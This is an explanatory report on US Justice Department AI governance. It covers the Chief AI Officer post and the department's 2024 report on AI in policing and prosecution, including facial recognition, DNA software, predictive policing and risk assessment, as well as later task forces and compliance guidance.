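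Work on AI in litigation may have suffered a more definite setback. Lawyers across the department use software with AI features to sort electronic evidence, and according to the 2024 inventory page, the department had begun writing a common policy for these tools. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-DOJ Official Says Trump Team Ditched Digital Litigation Focus* (2025) reports that John Haried, the department's electronic litigation director, left on 1 December 2025. In a farewell post, Haried wrote that the new leadership and the White House had "disbanded all of those institutional structures" that May and not replaced them.

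This account comes from one departing official, who said he was leaving well before he wanted to, but he was in a good position to know. His complaint was about a project from Trump's first term to help lawyers handle growing amounts of digital evidence, so it doesn't prove that the AI policy was abandoned too, though it does make it less clear who would have finished that policy.

### The search for a successor

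The department was still required to have a Chief AI Officer after Mayer left, but it has not made public who took over. Someone seems to have done at least part of the job, since the Department of Justice data report describes close work with an unnamed Chief AI Officer during 2025 on the new memo and that year's inventory. The White House's AI website used to list each agency's officer, but the list was gone by the fall of 2025.

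The Justice Department began advertising for a permanent officer on 21 May 2026, more than a year after Mayer left. The listing, *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer/Chief Science and Technology Advisor*, was for a full-time senior executive post paying $151,661 to $228,000 a year. The department later extended the application deadline from 5 June to 10 June.

The job was much like Mayer's. The officer would coordinate the department's AI governance, manage its AI risks and advise its leaders on science and technology. The job description now explicitly included forensic technology. Applicants needed experience in assessing bias, keeping humans involved in reviewing AI decisions, and deploying AI across a large organization. They also had to show a commitment to "the principles of the American founding", one of five general qualifications for senior executives. The department preferred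 but did not require an advanced technical degree. Because the post was permanent, it would suit a career official better than a professor on a year's leave.

The department has not publicly announced that it has filled the job. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* listed the Justice Department's AI chief as "Unknown" on 19 October 2026, four months after applications closed. That does not necessarily mean the job was vacant, and the list had the same entry for five other agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security. But Homeland Security's last known officer had left only that August, whereas the last person named for the Justice Department was still Mayer.

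The department has since given other officials a public role on AI. In November it created a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and to act as its main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Stephen Weiss, an associate deputy attorney general, co-chairs the task force. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance, developed in coordination with the task force, on how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance programs for AI. Weiss urged companies to limit what their AI agents can do, monitor the effects in real time and welcome independent testing. The announcement concerns other organizations' AI and does not mention a Chief AI Officer for the department's own AI.

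## Justice Department policy on AI in policing and prosecution

While Mayer was setting up controls on the Justice Department's own AI, the department was writing advice for police, courts, prisons and crime laboratories across the country. The main result was *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice*, a 77-page report dated 3 December 2024.

President Biden had ordered the report in Executive Order 14110. The order required the Attorney General to cover AI in sentencing, parole, bail, surveillance, crime forecasting, prison management and forensic work, and to consult the Department of Homeland Security and the White House science office. The department sent the president a less detailed version on 29 October and the full report five weeks later.

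### How the department prepared the report

Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco held six Justice AI roundtables in 2024 with police agencies, civil society groups, AI companies and academics. At least two went well beyond policing. According to the Department of Justice's *Update on Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco’s Justice AI Convenings*, Monaco discussed consumer protection, bulk data collection and biometric privacy with advocacy groups at the sixth. At an earlier one, she and members of the European Parliament discussed crime and foreign interference in elections.

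The National Institute of Justice, the department's research arm, asked the public for comments on the report. The Civil Rights Division held four meetings with federal, state and local agencies about AI and civil rights.

The report's closing disclaimer describes it as "non-binding", and neither police departments nor federal agencies have to follow it. The Department of Justice also accepted that small agencies might not manage every recommendation. To give the advice some force, it proposed that federal agencies that help pay for facial recognition make proper testing a condition of the money.

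### Identification and surveillance

Facial recognition software turns a face into a set of numbers, called a template, and scores how closely it matches other templates. A prison can use it to check an employee's face against one stored photo. An investigator with a picture of an unknown person has to search a whole database, and the FBI's system covers more than 67 million arrest photos. The software is fast and can produce leads that investigators might not get any other way, including to abducted children and trafficking victims.

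The software has improved a lot. In federal tests, the best algorithm of 2017 missed 22 percent of true matches, while by 2024 a miss rate below 1 percent was common. (The two figures allow for slightly different rates of false matches, but that hardly affects the comparison.)

The most serious risk is that police arrest the wrong person. The Department of Justice counted seven publicly reported mistaken arrests linked to facial recognition, and almost all of the people arrested were Black. Seven is a minimum, since some cases may never have become public, and nobody can calculate an error rate without complete figures on how often police use the software. The racial pattern is consistent with technical evidence that many systems in use in the United States produce more false matches for Black, Native American, Asian American and Pacific Islander faces, although some developers have recently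 narrowed the gap.

Federal test results are also a poor guide to how the software will perform in an investigation. The tests mostly use well-lit photos of people facing a nearby camera, whereas police often have a dim still from a surveillance camera mounted above the person's head. Searching a larger database doesn't solve this, because it raises the chance of finding a convincing lookalike as well as the right person.

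The department's main recommendation was to treat a facial recognition match as a lead that cannot establish probable cause or a person's identity without other evidence. A trained examiner, ideally one who is not working on the case, should compare the faces before investigators use the result. Agencies could hide the software's scores and rankings from the examiner, who might otherwise defer to them. The department was especially wary of commercial services that gather photos from the internet, such as Clearview AI, because the personal details attached to those photos are less reliable than government records.

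The same chapter covers license plate readers, which collect billions of records a year for police. They help find stolen cars and kidnapped children, but they sometimes misread a plate. The department advised agencies to set rules on where the cameras go, how long to keep the records and who may search them.

### Forensic analysis

In forensic work, AI can replace some of an examiner's personal judgment with methods that another laboratory can repeat. The best-developed example is probabilistic genotyping, which helps analysts interpret DNA that is damaged or comes from several people. The software estimates how probable the DNA evidence would be if the defendant had contributed to the sample, then divides that by how probable it would be if an unknown person had contributed instead. A result of 1,000 means the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the defendant contributed than if an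 unknown person did. The odds that the DNA is the defendant's also depend on the other evidence, so they are not necessarily 1,000 to 1.

A laboratory risks relying on a method that nobody has properly tested on the kind of sample it has. In 2016 the president's science advisers concluded that studies had validated probabilistic genotyping software for only some DNA mixtures, and they were concerned that the software's vendors had taken part in most of the research. Laboratories responded with joint studies, and vendors gave defense lawyers better access to their source code. A draft federal review in 2021 still found gaps. The Department of Justice nevertheless considered this response a good example, and suggested that laboratories run large joint studies of new AI methods early on.

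Its main recommendation was that laboratories validate a system before using it and leave the conclusion to a qualified examiner. It also recommended that they generally prefer models whose workings the examiner can explain, avoid licenses that hinder outside testing, and never test a system on the data its developer used to build it.

### Predictive policing

Some predictive policing tools forecast where crime is likely to cluster, and others try to identify people likely to commit a crime or become victims. The case for both is that violence is concentrated among small numbers of people and places, so a good forecast helps a city decide where to send patrols or social workers.

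The Department of Justice described the main danger as a feedback loop. Police record more crime in the neighborhoods they patrol most. A model trained on those records forecasts more crime there, so police send more officers, who record still more. The forecast appears to come true even if crime is just as common elsewhere. Police records are also incomplete, since victims reported only 41.5 percent of violent crimes and 31.8 percent of property crimes in 2022. By the end of the 2010s, many programs that scored individuals, including Chicago's, had shut down after complaints about their effectiveness, bias and effect on civil rights.

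The department recommended that police first agree with the community on what problem they want to solve, and consider whether something other than AI would solve it. It advised agencies that go ahead with AI to consider excluding from the training data any records from patrols that the model prompted. This directly addresses the feedback loop in which a model's predictions shape its later training data, though it may be hard to tell which arrests would have happened without those patrols.

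In a 2016 forecasting contest with data from Portland, Oregon, simple and sophisticated models were about equally accurate, which adds a practical reason for caution. The results come from one city, but the department sensibly concluded that the response to a forecast may matter more than the algorithm behind it, and that a small gain in accuracy may not justify an expensive system that nobody can interpret.

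### Risk assessment

Risk assessment tools estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. Judges use them for bail and sentencing, and prison and parole officials use them after conviction. According to the Department of Justice, a well-designed tool can outperform human judgment alone, which could allow courts to release more people who pose little danger.

Even the better tools leave a great deal of uncertainty. In a California comparison of several pretrial tools, between a sixth and a quarter of people with the highest possible score were later arrested for a violent offense.

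Fairness is harder still, because a tool can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose a tool labels 500 of the 1,000 people in one group as high risk, and 200 of the 1,000 people in another. In both groups, 60 percent of the people with that label go on to reoffend, so the label is equally accurate for both. But if half of the first group and a fifth of the second reoffend overall, the tool has mislabeled 40 percent of the people in the first group who did not reoffend, and only 10 percent of those in the second. Researchers have shown that, under realistic assumptions, no tool can be equal on all such measures at once, so an agency has to decide which kind of unfairness matters more.

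The department made its firmest recommendations about risk assessment tools. It said agencies should use a tool only if its expected benefits clearly outweigh its risks, and should first test it on the people it will assess. They should not use a tool if trade secrecy hides how its model works. The tool should also predict the outcome that the decision is about. Most prison classification tools do not, because they estimate reoffending after release, when the prison needs to know who is likely to cause trouble inside.

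### The rule against relying on AI alone

The broadest rule is that AI output "should not be the sole basis" for a high-impact decision. The Department of Justice's examples are whether there is cause for an arrest and how long a sentence should be. A person must check the output and have some other reason for the decision. If facial recognition suggests a suspect in a robbery, for instance, a detective would need more evidence before making an arrest, such as a fingerprint or phone records that place the suspect nearby.

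The rule's weakness is the word "sole", because a second piece of evidence may depend on the first. If a witness picks the suspect's photo out of a lineup, the identification may not be independent support, since the software chose this person for resembling the robber and the witness may have done the same. The department called witness identification a complex issue and noted that at least one police force, Detroit's, requires independent and reliable evidence beyond a facial recognition lead before holding a lineup. Detroit's rule is better, but the department did not recommend it to all police forces.

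### Mayer's part in the report

The Department of Justice listed no authors for the report and did not credit Mayer with any of it. His name appears only in two footnotes, one citing the press release that announced his appointment and the other citing a 2022 law review article he wrote with Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky. The article is cited in a discussion of how a cutoff between risk categories can separate two very similar people. That citation is weak evidence that he worked on the chapter, since the report also cites Narayanan and Upturn's David Robinson, neither of whom worked for the department.

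*US Justice developing AI use guidelines for law enforcement, civil rights*, an October 2024 article in the trade publication Biometric Update, cites Michelle Ramsden, a lawyer in the department's privacy office. She said that the Emerging Technology Board, which Mayer normally chaired, was in charge of new guidelines on AI for law enforcement. But the draft she described may have been the department's compliance plan, which came out that month.

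The record doesn't show whether Mayer drafted the department's 77-page report on AI, commented on it or only received a copy. The department probably consulted him, since he was its chief adviser on the subject.

### Other AI measures

The department's other main measures came from Monaco's office or the Criminal Division, and the first of them predates Mayer.

| Date | Measure | Responsible official or office |
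|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Interim facial recognition policy | Deputy Attorney General's office, before Mayer arrived |
| February 2024 | Longer sentences for dangerous misuse of AI | Deputy Attorney General Monaco |
| April 2024 | Support for researchers who test AI for bias | John T. Lynch Jr., Criminal Division |
| September 2024 | Guidance on companies' compliance programs | Criminal Division, at Monaco's direction |

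The facial recognition policy is binding on the department's own staff, while the 2024 report only gives advice. Staff may not rely on a match alone to identify someone. They also may not search for a person solely because of activity the First Amendment protects, such as attending a protest. Anyone who uses or approves a system needs training. The Department of Justice's *Shaping the Department’s Artificial Intelligence Efforts*, a summary of the Deputy Attorney General's work from 2021 to 2025, lists facial recognition guidance among that office's achievements.

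The policy was still interim a year later, when the department described it in the December 2024 report, and it is unclear whether a final version followed. Biometric Update has since reported that the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which is part of Homeland Security, expanded their use of facial recognition in protest investigations. This expansion would not necessarily break the policy. The word "solely" leaves the same kind of gap as "sole basis", because an investigator who suspects a protester of a crime has a second reason for the search.

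Within about a month of Mayer's arrival, Monaco announced in a speech at Oxford that prosecutors would seek longer sentences where the misuse of AI had made a crime significantly more dangerous. Because judges decide sentences, her office also pursued an AI-specific increase in the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which judges consult. Monaco also told the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint effort with the Commerce Department, to make AI its top enforcement priority.

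Mayer had made his name by testing companies' software from outside. The measure closest to that work was a letter sent to the Copyright Office on 15 April 2024 by Lynch, who headed the section on computer crime and intellectual property. Copyright law restricts bypassing the digital locks on software, which can put outside testers at legal risk. Lynch supported a safe harbor for researchers who independently test AI systems for bias, and noted that the department itself benefits from such research, for example in civil rights cases. In October the Criminal Division announced that it would also bring researchers and companies together to discuss how it could support this work. The Department of Justice did not mention any contribution by Mayer.

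Prosecutors use the September guidance to judge a company's compliance program, its internal system for preventing and detecting crime. They consider whether the program worked at the time of the offense and whether it works when they decide on charges. Their assessment can affect the penalty and whether the company has to accept an outside monitor. The 2024 update added an expectation that companies manage the risks of AI. Before the update, Monaco and the Criminal Division met with compliance executives to hear how their companies were using AI.

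### The report after January 2025

The report was never binding, so there was nothing to repeal when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. But its many references to M-24-10 became outdated in April, when M-25-21 replaced that memo.

That same month, the Council on Criminal Justice's *DOJ Report on AI in Criminal Justice* (2025) called the report "a valuable resource" despite the change in policy. The council, a criminal justice policy organization, argued that the problems the report describes exist regardless of the regulations. This is right, since a change of president does not affect how likely a blurry photo is to produce a false match. But the council's paper is mostly summary and does not record how civil liberties groups or police responded.

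The department recommended controls on facial recognition and predictive policing but no general ban on either, which gave supporters of a ban grounds for objecting. Some places have banned police use of facial recognition altogether. Police also had grounds for objecting, because a small force would struggle to pay for all the testing, auditing and public consultation.

Some of the report's advice matches what the department still does. In the Marshals' 2025 entry for Clearview, for example, a match is only a lead, but the interim policy had already ruled out relying on a match alone, so this practice can't be attributed to the report. The department has been slower to follow its own advice on assessing risks before deployment, as the FBI's unfinished impact assessments show.

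### The Super Intelligence Task Force

The department's newest AI body, the Super Intelligence Task Force of November 2026, has a different purpose from the 2024 report. It will lead prosecutions involving AI and take over the unit that sues states over their AI laws, according to *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is also supposed to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", as quoted in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026).

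Pursuing criminals who use AI continues an effort Monaco started. Suing states is unlike anything in the 2024 measures, which left states free to set their own rules for police.

The two administrations are closest on corporate compliance. In 2024, AI was one topic in the department's general guide, whereas on 3 December 2026 the department issued a nine-page memo devoted to AI. Under the memo, companies that develop or use AI should have strict internal controls, and find and fix problems quickly. But Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reported that the department stressed it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI. The memo sets out how prosecutors will apply existing law and does not create new rules for AI.
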